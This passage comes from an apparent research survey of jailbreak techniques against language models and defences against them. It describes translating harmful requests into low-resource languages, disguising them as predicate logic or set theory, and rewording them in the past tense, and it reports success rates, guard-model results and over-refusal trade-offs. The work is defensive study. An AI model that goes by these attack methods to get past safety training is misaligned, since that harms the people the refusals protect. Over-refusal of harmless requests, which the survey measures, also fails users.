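| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

For GPT-3.5, the rise in unsafe replies from medium- to low-resource languages depends on Bengali, where 28.3% of replies were unsafe. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged about 8%, below the medium-resource group. The trend depends less on Bengali in GPT-4, where Swahili and Javanese averaged about 9%.

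GPT-4 looks much safer here than in the experiment by Yong and colleagues, who used the same version. The choice of languages probably explains most of the difference, because the two papers' results for Bengali are close (12.7% and 13.3%). Bengali is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, but Yong and colleagues classify it as mid-resource.

In the intentional case, Deng and colleagues put an English role-play prompt in front of the translated request. Unsafe replies averaged 80.9% on GPT-3.5 and 40.7% on GPT-4, compared with 72.1% and 28.3% when the request was also in English. The role-play prompt accounted for most of the unsafe replies, and how well resourced the language was made little difference. If the attacker could choose the best of the nine languages for each request, GPT-4's rate rose to 79.05%. This is close to the 79.04% from Yong and colleagues only by coincidence, since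 their figure does not involve a role-play prompt.

### Unsafe answers and useless ones

When Deng and colleagues translated the role-play prompt as well, unsafe replies from GPT-3.5 fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. The model apparently could not follow the translated instructions well enough to give an unsafe reply. Weak command of a language therefore makes a model less likely to refuse, but also less likely to give a useful answer.

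Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two effects separately on GPT-4. They defined

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + refused),

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all.

In nine high-resource languages, at least 98% of replies were relevant (the following rate), and between 0% and 2% of those relevant replies were harmful (the harmful rate). In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 25% to 38%, but the following rate dropped to between 65% and 82%. Because the harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, it overstates how often a request gets a harmful answer. In Igbo, for example, 72% of replies were relevant and 38% of those were harmful, so about 27% of requests got a harmful answer.

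A judge that can't distinguish the two effects will give scores that are too high or too low. That is how translation could score 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another in the experiment described earlier.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and scored a 30% sample of the replies. Native speakers labelled harmfulness and comprehension separately. Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, so its low rate of harmful replies in Yoruba (1%, compared with 13% in English) doesn't show that it was safe. GPT-4o mini understood far more, and its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba while harmful replies rose from 18% to 41%.

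A model can understand a language and still be safe in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55% of them and gave harmful replies to 6%, a lower rate than in English. The comprehension scores may be unreliable, though, because GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, which is hard to believe unless the annotators sometimes marked a refusal as a failure to understand.

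### Newer models

By 2025, some models resisted attacks that simply translated the request. Broomfield and colleagues sent six models text requests in Welsh and Tamil, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no harmful replies in either language. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 24% of the time in Welsh and 8% in Tamil, compared with 10% in English. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 2% of the time or less in all three languages.

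Gemini's 0% result is encouraging but not conclusive. The published margins of error imply about 50 requests per language, so a true success rate of up to about 6% could have produced no successes. The models as a group properly understood only about 45% of the translated text requests, so some of the apparent resistance may have been confusion. Translation attacks also scored 0% on two newer models in a comparison that a later section covers.

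*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent test and covers seven African languages. It combines requests translated from an existing English set with requests adapted to African settings or written for them. A judge model labels each reply as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected reply neither refuses nor gives what the prompt asked for. The table shows the percentages for prompts sent without any added jailbreak, averaged over six of the languages.

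| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African languages | Refused: English | Refused: African languages | Deflected: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 12.6 |
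| Average of 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 20.1 |

On average, changing the language barely raised the share of harmful replies. Refusals fell by 15 percentage points, but deflections rose by nearly as much. Akinode and colleagues attribute most deflections to poor comprehension, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also deflected 22% of the English prompts, which poor comprehension can't explain. Some deflections may be harmless answers that avoid the request.

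For some models, the subject matter mattered more than the language. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 1% of the original requests in English and about 3% in the African languages. When the team rewrote the same requests with local names and institutions, the rates rose to 7% and about 11%. The rewritten requests are more specific and not exact equivalents, so testing only with translated English requests may miss part of the risk. The test was also harder for GPT-5.2 than for the other models, because the team had dropped locally written prompts that it refused easily.

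Native speakers checked 1,500 replies from five of the models and agreed with the judge model only 65% of the time. Agreement ranged from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. The native speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's replies to their subset of 50 prompts harmful, nearly three times the judge model's figure for the full set. The prompts in the subset may have been harder, but the true rates in these languages remain quite uncertain.

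The gap also varies among open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated prompts broke the Olmo, Gemma and Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, while Llama failed most often in English.

### Mixed languages and unusual scripts

Many multilingual speakers switch languages within a sentence, for example by using the English word "quiz" in a Yoruba question. According to Anyanwu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yoo and colleagues found that such mixing raised attack success by nearly 47% over English-only prompts. Akinode and colleagues instead compared mixed prompts with prompts entirely in an African language. Adding English words reduced deflections, but average attack success fell by between 1 and 8 percentage points for the six models with published breakdowns. Familiar English words may help a model recognise harm as well as understand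 the request. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines.

Script matters separately from the amount of training text. Amharic has about as much text available as Hausa, but models deflected Amharic prompts much more often. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the cause is its Ge'ez script, which current models split into many more tokens than Latin script. Writing a language in another language's alphabet, as with the romanised Hindi discussed below, causes a related problem for filters.

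### One refusal mechanism, many languages

Experiments on open models suggest that gaps in refusal between languages arise because a model triggers one shared mechanism unreliably, rather than because it learns refusal separately in each language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal directions to 14 languages. When they computed the direction from English prompts alone and erased it from the model's activations, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance to about 90% or more in the languages where the models had previously refused reliably.

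Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 2 9B then complied with no harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

The weakness seems to lie in recognising harm, a step before refusing. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two fairly distinct groups. Wang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two groups, which suggests that it had only partly recognised them as harmful. This fits the distinction Zhao and colleagues draw between recognising harm and refusing.

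The separation doesn't fully predict how often a model complies. Yoruba had a higher separation score than German on Llama, but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. It also complied with 25% in Japanese and 29% in Korean, neither of which is short of training text.

The Yoruba figure probably exaggerates the danger, because Wang and colleagues relied on an automatic judge that may have counted nonsense as compliance. When Anyanwu and colleagues tested the same Llama model with different prompts, native speakers found that it understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful replies to 11%. This problem is less likely to affect Wang and colleagues' experiments with directions in the other languages, where the model had refused most requests to begin with.

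### Safety training in more languages

One remedy is to translate the safety examples. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few English samples and had it write 50 more examples, 30% about unsafe requests and the rest ordinary, then translate them into nine languages. Fine-tuning the model on the resulting 500 examples cut the rate of unsafe replies from 10.2% to 4.0% for plain requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% for requests with the role-play prompt. The test used the same nine languages, so it doesn't show whether the protection extends to other languages.

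As Deng and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in the training data from none to all, the model became safer but did worse on two multilingual tests of general ability. They suspect that the brief refusals in the data partly caused the decline.

Shen, Tan and colleagues had less success with Llama 2 7B. Before any safety training, its harmful rate was similar in high-resource and low-resource languages (77.4% and 80.4%). Fine-tuning on translated examples reduced the rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, and reinforcement learning reduced them to 66.0% and 78.0%. The rates for Meta's own chat version were 35.6% and 57.0%. Safety training therefore created most of the gap, because it helped high-resource languages more. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help even that language group. Shen, Tan and colleagues conclude that the shortage of pretraining text is the real obstacle.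 GPT-3.5 was presumably more capable in its nine languages, which may be why translated examples worked there.

Later methods still work less well in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) compares a direct edit to a small Llama model's weights with an existing training method called MPO, using 313 harmful prompts per language. In Japanese, unsafe replies fell from 149 to 81 with the edit and 78 with MPO. In Bengali they fell only from 179 to 144 with the edit and 152 with MPO, and in Hebrew they rose from 109 to 115 and 135 respectively. An average over all eight languages would still show a clear improvement for both methods.

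Better training data may help. *How I Aligned Your Model* generates training prompts from templates with slots for local groups, institutions and events, instead of translating sentences about American ones. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

### Translating the request before checking it

A developer could instead translate every message into English and rely on the model's English safety training. The rewriting guard by Broomfield and colleagues could in principle do this, but they tested it only on image attacks, not on translated text.

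Some indirect evidence suggests that translation preserves what a safety check needs. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had a judge compare replies in their original languages and again after translation into English. The averages hardly changed, and the two sets of verdicts on individual replies correlated at about 0.8. That is good enough for research averages, but a filter has to judge individual messages correctly.

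Translation is also least reliable for the languages where it is most needed. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it often lost the accents that distinguish words, and they found that commercial chat models frequently refused to translate harmful prompts. Such refusals could block a legitimate request, such as a moderator's question about a threatening message. Translation also delays every conversation that isn't in English.

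### Guard models in many languages

Most guard models initially supported only a few languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) notes that Llama Guard supports eight, and that PolyGuard, which covers 17, relies heavily on machine-translated training data. The table gives F1 scores that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Average over all languages |
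|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 85.0 |

WildGuard works very well in English but is nearly useless in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 performs more evenly across languages but misses many harmful prompts in all of them. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that about 95% of the RTP-LX prompts it flagged were harmful, but it flagged only 29% of the harmful ones.

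Qwen3Guard does much better across languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a middle category for controversial content, which the strict mode treats as unsafe and the loose mode treats as safe. Qwen3Guard's average here was almost the same in both modes.

A guard can be trained without examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a small classifier on 13 high-resource languages from across the clusters. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) presents a detector for 11 languages, designed to learn a representation of harmful intent that doesn't depend on the language. According to the paper, jailbreaks are harder to distinguish from harmless prompts in low-resource languages because labelled examples are scarce.

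*MrGuard* (2025) checks whether a guard gives the same verdict on a prompt in different languages. This is a useful test of consistency, but a guard could score perfectly by missing the same harmful prompts in every language.

Moderation systems can also score well on toxic prompts while relying on vocabulary. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes, some of which share the same offensive word. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. The test covered hate speech rather than requests to a chatbot, but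 a guard that can't distinguish a slur from its reclaimed use will probably make similar mistakes with prompts.

### The cost to speakers

A filter can fail speakers of a small language by blocking their ordinary messages or by missing harmful ones. Sabadin and colleagues point out that adjusting the threshold reduces one failure but increases the other. They also found that if a report gives only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. For example, if a filter in front of the museum guide cannot process Welsh and therefore flags nothing in it, its false-alarm rate in Welsh is zero, but it blocks no harmful Welsh messages.

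Chat models show a similar pattern on harmless requests. Akinode and colleagues sent eight models 100 harmless look-alikes of harmful prompts. The models often refused in every language, with no clear difference between English and the African languages, but they deflected more in the African languages. DeepSeek 3.2 deflected 11% of the prompts in English and 39% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2 reportedly refused 72% of the harmless English prompts, but that is surprisingly high for a commercial chatbot, and the native speakers checked only replies to harmful prompts. The rise in deflections is more believable, and it means that speakers of African languages get worse answers even where they don't get more refusals.

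Safety training may disadvantage speakers of some languages more than speakers of others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* finds that this disadvantage varies between languages by much more than translation quality could explain.

Local data can narrow these gaps. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier for English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil as people use them in Singapore. The classifier outperformed several commercial and open systems across 17 tests, and Singapore's government uses it. Few small languages have a government technology agency to support them, but money is not always the main obstacle. At the rates Akinode and colleagues paid, translating and checking their prompts cost less than $500 per language. Anyanwu and colleagues had trouble finding qualified Yoruba annotators and could use only two.

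## Formal logic, mathematics and other changes of task

The museum guide may still recognise a request for the quiz answers when it is made in Welsh. In instruction reinterpretation, the visitor instead gives the guide a different task, such as a proof to finish or a puzzle to solve, with the quiz answers somewhere in the solution. If the guide takes up this task, they focus on completing it instead of deciding whether to help.

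These prompts turn a harmful request into a task that calls for an answer, such as completing a proof, finishing a document or describing what people did in the past. The new task competes with the model's tendency to refuse, because refusing is almost never the right response to a mathematics problem, for example. Mismatched generalisation also contributes, since safety training examples rarely look like mathematics. Templates that disguise the task rank highest in a controlled comparison described in a later section.

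### A dinner party in symbols

Predicate logic is a notation for stating exactly what a sentence claims. In it, "every guest brings a dish" becomes

∀*x* (Guest(*x*) → ∃*y* (Dish(*y*) ∧ Brings(*x*, *y*))).

The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". The formula therefore reads: for every *x*, if *x* is a guest, then there is some *y* that is a dish and that *x* brings. It is more precise than the English, which could also mean that all the guests bring the same dish. That reading has a different formula:

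∃*y* (Dish(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (Guest(*x*) → Brings(*x*, *y*))).

A reader who knows the notation can recover the sentence and reason with it, for example by concluding from "Ana is a guest" that Ana brings a dish. But the formula doesn't keep the English grammar, and a logician could replace the remaining words with single letters and a key to their meanings. Trained refusals depend on patterns of wording. Xue and colleagues found that they weaken even when a paraphrase moves away from the training examples, and a formula differs from those examples much more than a paraphrase does.

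Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, checked whether requests keep their meaning in this notation. They translated formulas back into ordinary language and compared the results with the originals using BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The score was 0.95 out of 1 in English and 0.90 to 0.93 in four other languages. These scores are weak evidence, since the two readings of the dinner-party sentence would probably score almost the same. In a better check, three doctoral candidates per language, in logic or linguistics, assessed the formulas independently and agreed almost perfectly.

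In an earlier paper, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Using a small text-comparison model, they found an average similarity of only 0.27 between harmful questions and their mathematical versions, which they describe as a substantial shift in meaning. The low score more likely reflects the change in wording, because the comparison model was not one of the models under attack, and a target model that had lost the meaning could not have given a relevant answer.

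### How often the reformulated requests work

Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 120 harmful questions as mathematics problems, then sent them to the target models with sampling randomness turned off. The HarmBench classifier judged 73.6% of the replies harmful, compared with about 1% for the plain questions. The "13 models" in this average are 11, because the team counted two Gemini models twice, with and without Google's adjustable safety filters. Excluding the runs without filters lowers the average only to 73.5%. The filters made little difference. Turning them off raised the success rate from 74.2% to 75.0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 65.8% to 73.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

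Peng and colleagues tested six models with predicate-logic versions of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The average success rate within five attempts was 84.3% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases, 81.3% when judged by Llama 3 70B and 64.0% when judged by GPT-4. On the first attempt alone, the rates by the same three measures were 70.0%, 63.7% and 41.8%. For the plain requests, the rates within five attempts were 17.0%, 2.3% and 3.6%.

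The widest comparison is in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026). The researchers had a helper model rewrite requests in set theory, formal logic or the mathematics of quantum mechanics. They tried each version once on each of eight models, with GPT-5 Nano as the judge. The table gives success rates in per cent on 159 requests from HarmBench.

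| Model | Plain request | Set theory | Formal logic | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
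| Vicuna 13B | 22.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 21.4 |

The two GPT-5 models resisted best, but their advantage depends on the requests. On the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, set-theory prompts succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5 and formal-logic prompts 48%. Part of GPT-5's resistance also came from OpenAI's interface, which blocked some requests about biology and weapons of mass destruction before they reached the model. Success rates on Vicuna were fairly low, probably because it is weaker at mathematics. Quantum-mechanics prompts worked no better on it than asking plainly.

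Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Flash did about as badly as Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that formal-logic prompts succeeded on 56% of requests to the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, even with a defence in place, though that defence has almost no effect on text-only prompts.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formal logic has an edge over set theory on the GPT-5 models, averaging 42.1% against 37.1%. This difference is too small to rely on, because set theory did better on GPT-5 in one of the two request sets, and just repeating the whole prompt lowered the formal-logic rate on GPT-4o mini from 58.5% to 50.9%.

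### Notation or instructions

The attacks combine a mathematical version of the request with instructions about the answer. Bethany and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so the mathematics could in principle contribute little to their 73.6% attack success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of notation with three "surface" methods, which add mathematical decoration to a request but leave its words readable. On the only four of the eight models where they tested these methods, the decorated HarmBench requests succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 8% for plain requests and 56% for full reformulations. Symbols by themselves therefore had very little effect, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet they made the attack less successful than asking plainly.

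The paper concludes that the depth of the reformulation determines whether an attack works, but acknowledges that the two groups of prompts also differ in length, complexity and formatting. The two groups also came with different instructions, which is a more serious problem for the conclusion.

Peng and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping the surrounding text but replacing the formula with the original request. Average success within five attempts across five models fell from 81% to 2%, as scored by Llama 3 70B. When they restored the formula and removed only an introductory phrase about context, it was 70%. Every version of the prompt kept the closing instruction, so the experiment shows that the formula is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

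Together, the two papers rule out the simplest explanations, since decoration alone fails and so do the added instructions alone. Neither paper tested a full reformulation without instructions about the answer. Another useful test would be to have the same helper model rewrite each request as an ordinary word problem of similar length, with no symbols. In *Decoy Images*, a disguise that relies on meaning and uses no notation succeeded on between 32% and 43% of requests to three small open models. This is some evidence that symbols are not essential, and it points to the change of task as the main cause.

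### Whether the answers are usable

The model's answer is usable only if its solution to the exercise also answers the original question. Peng and colleagues found that small models often lost track of the formulas in Chinese and Japanese and, without refusing, gave replies that missed the point.

The measured frequency of this depends on the judge. For Japanese, the average success rate within five attempts was 95.0% with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 53.0% with GPT-4. For Chinese, GPT-4 gave the higher rate, 87.8% compared with 66.4% for Llama. The team translated the judges' instructions as well as the requests, so the translated instructions may account for part of the difference. *Decoy Images* reports a similar problem with requests disguised as program code. Four judges scored the same stored replies, and their results differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they differed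 on whether half-completed code counted as a success.

Bethany and colleagues compared their classifier with human judgements on 100 replies and found 87% agreement. The true success rate would be about 61% if the other 13% were all failures wrongly counted as successes, and about 87% if they were all missed successes. Either way, the attack clearly got past refusals. Zhang and colleagues had no human labels, and they acknowledge that their yes-or-no verdicts do not show whether a reply could be used.

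None of the three papers checked whether the answers were correct. This matters more for technical instructions, which may be useless if they are faulty, than for propaganda, which does harm if it is fluent.

### Questions about the past

A prompt can change the task without using symbols. Changing "How do I bake rye bread?" to "How did people bake rye bread?" turns a request for instructions into a question about history, but one good answer could serve both. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the 100 requests in JailbreakBench this way, with up to 20 versions of each.

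On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for plain requests to 88% for past-tense ones, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 88% counts a request as successful if any of 20 past-tense attempts worked. The rate for a single attempt was 57%, which is the fairer comparison with 1%. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, the 20-attempt rate was 65%. Among the other models, the rate ranged from 27% on Llama 3 8B to 98% on R2D2 with GPT-4 as the judge. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically against computed suffixes.

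The future tense was less effective, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense had reached 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training examples may contain more hypothetical or future-oriented requests, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent, and their results fit both explanations.

The attack worked best on requests that general knowledge could answer, and less well on requests for a very specific piece of writing. It also worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain the same revealing words in any tense.

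OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, complied with 84% and 78% of the requests when GPT-4 was the judge, and with 50% each when Llama 3 70B was. Their answers were often less specific, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. In the summaries of their reasoning, the models sometimes flagged a request as possibly harmful and then treated it as historical. The rewording affects the reasoning only indirectly, unlike the attacks in the next section, which target the reasoning chain itself.

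Peng and colleagues found a much lower success rate when they reran past-tense rewording as a comparison, using the same requests and judges. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 4% of requests within five attempts, as judged by Llama 3 70B, compared with 66% within 20 attempts in the original paper. Having fewer attempts probably explains only some of the gap. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the rerun may have used less varied rewordings.

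### Requests in technical language

A harmful request can also be disguised as an ordinary engineering assignment. In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) wrote 400 design tasks that hid dangerous purposes behind professional language, along with 100 harmless prompts, and tested them on small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. By GPT-4o's grading, the models complied fully with 94.25% of the harmful tasks and rejected the rest.

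That figure is hard to interpret as an attack success rate. The other experiments begin with a request that the model refuses and then reword it. Zheng and colleagues wrote their tasks in disguised form from the start and report no plain versions, so it is unclear how many the models would have refused without the disguise. Some of the tasks could plausibly come from a legitimate engineer. The paper also reports identical patterns of compliance for all three models, which is surprising for models from different developers, so the scoring should be checked.

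The harmless prompts were much simpler than the harmful ones, so differences in quality may partly reflect difficulty. The judge, GPT-4o, also wrongly gave low safety marks to a harmless response, a short story about a friendly robot that helps a gardener, because the story contained no technical precautions.

The benchmark is more useful as an example of a *dual-use* request, one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Translating the dinner-party formula back into English recovers its whole meaning, but translating a dual-use question still leaves it unclear who is asking and why.

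### Restating the request in plain language

If a guard model cannot recognise a request written in symbols, another model could first translate it back into ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues proposed this for mathematical prompts but did not build it. Other researchers have built versions that work at different points in the conversation.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes a system that lets the model write a reply, then infers a plain request that could have produced it. If the model refuses the inferred request, the system withholds the reply. *SAID* (2025) describes a system that has the target model reduce the prompt to its core intentions. The system then gives each intention back to the model with a short safety text before it, and rejects the whole prompt if the model refuses any of them.

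Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test, in *Blind, Not Weak*. They built a preprocessor that copies out any text in an image and restates the request in one or two plain sentences for a guard model to check. They tested it on requests disguised in 11 ways, including as set theory, formal logic, Base64 and program code. Six of the 11 disguises put the text in an image.

Restating sharply reduced the success of most individual disguises, including the mathematical ones. But an attacker can choose among disguises, so the team also reported any-variant rates, which count an attack as successful if at least one of the 11 disguises works. The table gives these rates in per cent for two guard models protecting Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and over-refusal on harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

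| Setup | WildGuard: attack success | WildGuard: over-refusal | Llama Guard 3: attack success | Llama Guard 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89 | 26 | 89 | 26 |
| Guard reads the original | 77 | 48 | 66 | 29 |
| Guard reads the restatement | 68 | 62 | 78 | 33 |
| Guard reads both texts | 43 | 83 | 49 | 36 |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests in code form but only 21% after they were restated in prose, apparently because it had been responding to features of the code that the restatement removed. Attack success fell from 66% when the guard checked only the original text to 49% when it checked both versions. With WildGuard, checking both versions also caused the system to refuse five out of six harmless prompts.

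No configuration in the main experiment brought attack success to 40% or below while keeping over-refusal under 70%. Combining the preprocessor with a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote lowered attack success to 30%, with over-refusal at 84%, but the team tested this combination on only one pairing of guard and target. The harmless prompts are hard cases, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Both target models are small, and Broomfield and colleagues got a much better trade-off on image prompts when GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering. A stronger model may restate requests more faithfully, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

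A developer could save money by restating only suspicious prompts, but would first have to detect them. *Decoy Images* reports that a detector based on GPT-4.1 mini flagged nearly all prompts disguised as code, only 12% to 16% of those disguised as formal logic, and at most 1% of ordinary harmless requests. The experiment used the detector to trigger a different defence, but any defence that relies on this detector would miss most of the formal-logic prompts.

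Simple reminders take even fewer resources. Peng and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, which adds text telling the model to behave responsibly. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it cut the success rate of formal-logic attacks from 70% to 6% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 81% to 70% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama Guard 3 was more consistent, leaving success rates of 22% to 29% on all five models tested. This was worse than the reminder on Llama 3 8B but better on the other four. Llama Guard 3 classified about 36% of the logical prompts as safe.

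*Decoy Images* tested a longer checklist that tells the model to look for hidden harm and break complex tasks into parts. As a system prompt, it held the success rate of formal-logic attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 7%. When the researchers wrapped it around the user's message instead, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 14% on Claude and from 11% to 91% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Models evidently differ a lot in how literally they follow an instruction to be suspicious.

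### Adding the new forms to safety training

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse the kind of prompt that succeeds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed in. They tested the fine-tuned models on 50 other requests. The table shows attack success within 20 attempts, as judged by GPT-4, and how often the models refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

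| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The protection carried over to requests that were not in the training data. Over-refusal depended heavily on the training mixture. With 2% refusals in the mixture, about two-thirds of the successful attacks stopped working and over-refusal rose by only three percentage points. Eliminating the remaining attacks raised over-refusal to 22%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this trade-off.

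They did not test whether the fine-tuned model also resisted other changes of task, such as the future tense. They also did not specifically test harmless questions about the past, which the model is most likely to refuse by mistake. For example, a model trained to refuse past-tense requests could learn to refuse a history teacher who asks how people made weapons or committed frauds.

Mathematics would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues introduced formal logic as an alternative to set theory, and it worked about equally well. A developer could train a model on both and still face attacks that use a third formalism. None of the three mathematics papers tried such training, so how far it would generalise is unknown. The training data would also need plenty of harmless proofs, or the model might start refusing students' legitimate requests.

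### Judging the answer instead of the request

A disguise changes the request, but the answer is of little use to the attacker unless it contains the harmful information in a form they can read. This is a reason to check the model's answers for harmful content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly argue that rejecting harmful outputs seems easier than anticipating every possible input.

OpenAI has built this idea into training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who might be planning a celebration or an explosion. The paper shows that the older model o3 answered a technical question about fireworks in full, but refused a request for the same information when slightly different wording made the purpose sound more suspicious.

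Safe-completion training begins with example replies of three kinds: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply then earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully helpful but seriously unsafe reply earns 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe reply that helps with part of the task 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore does best by helping as much as it safely can. If a visitor disguises a request for tomorrow's quiz answers as a puzzle, the guide could explain the exhibits that the quiz covers without giving the answers away.

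If a user openly states a wish to cause harm, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would otherwise provide.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and openly malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

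Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

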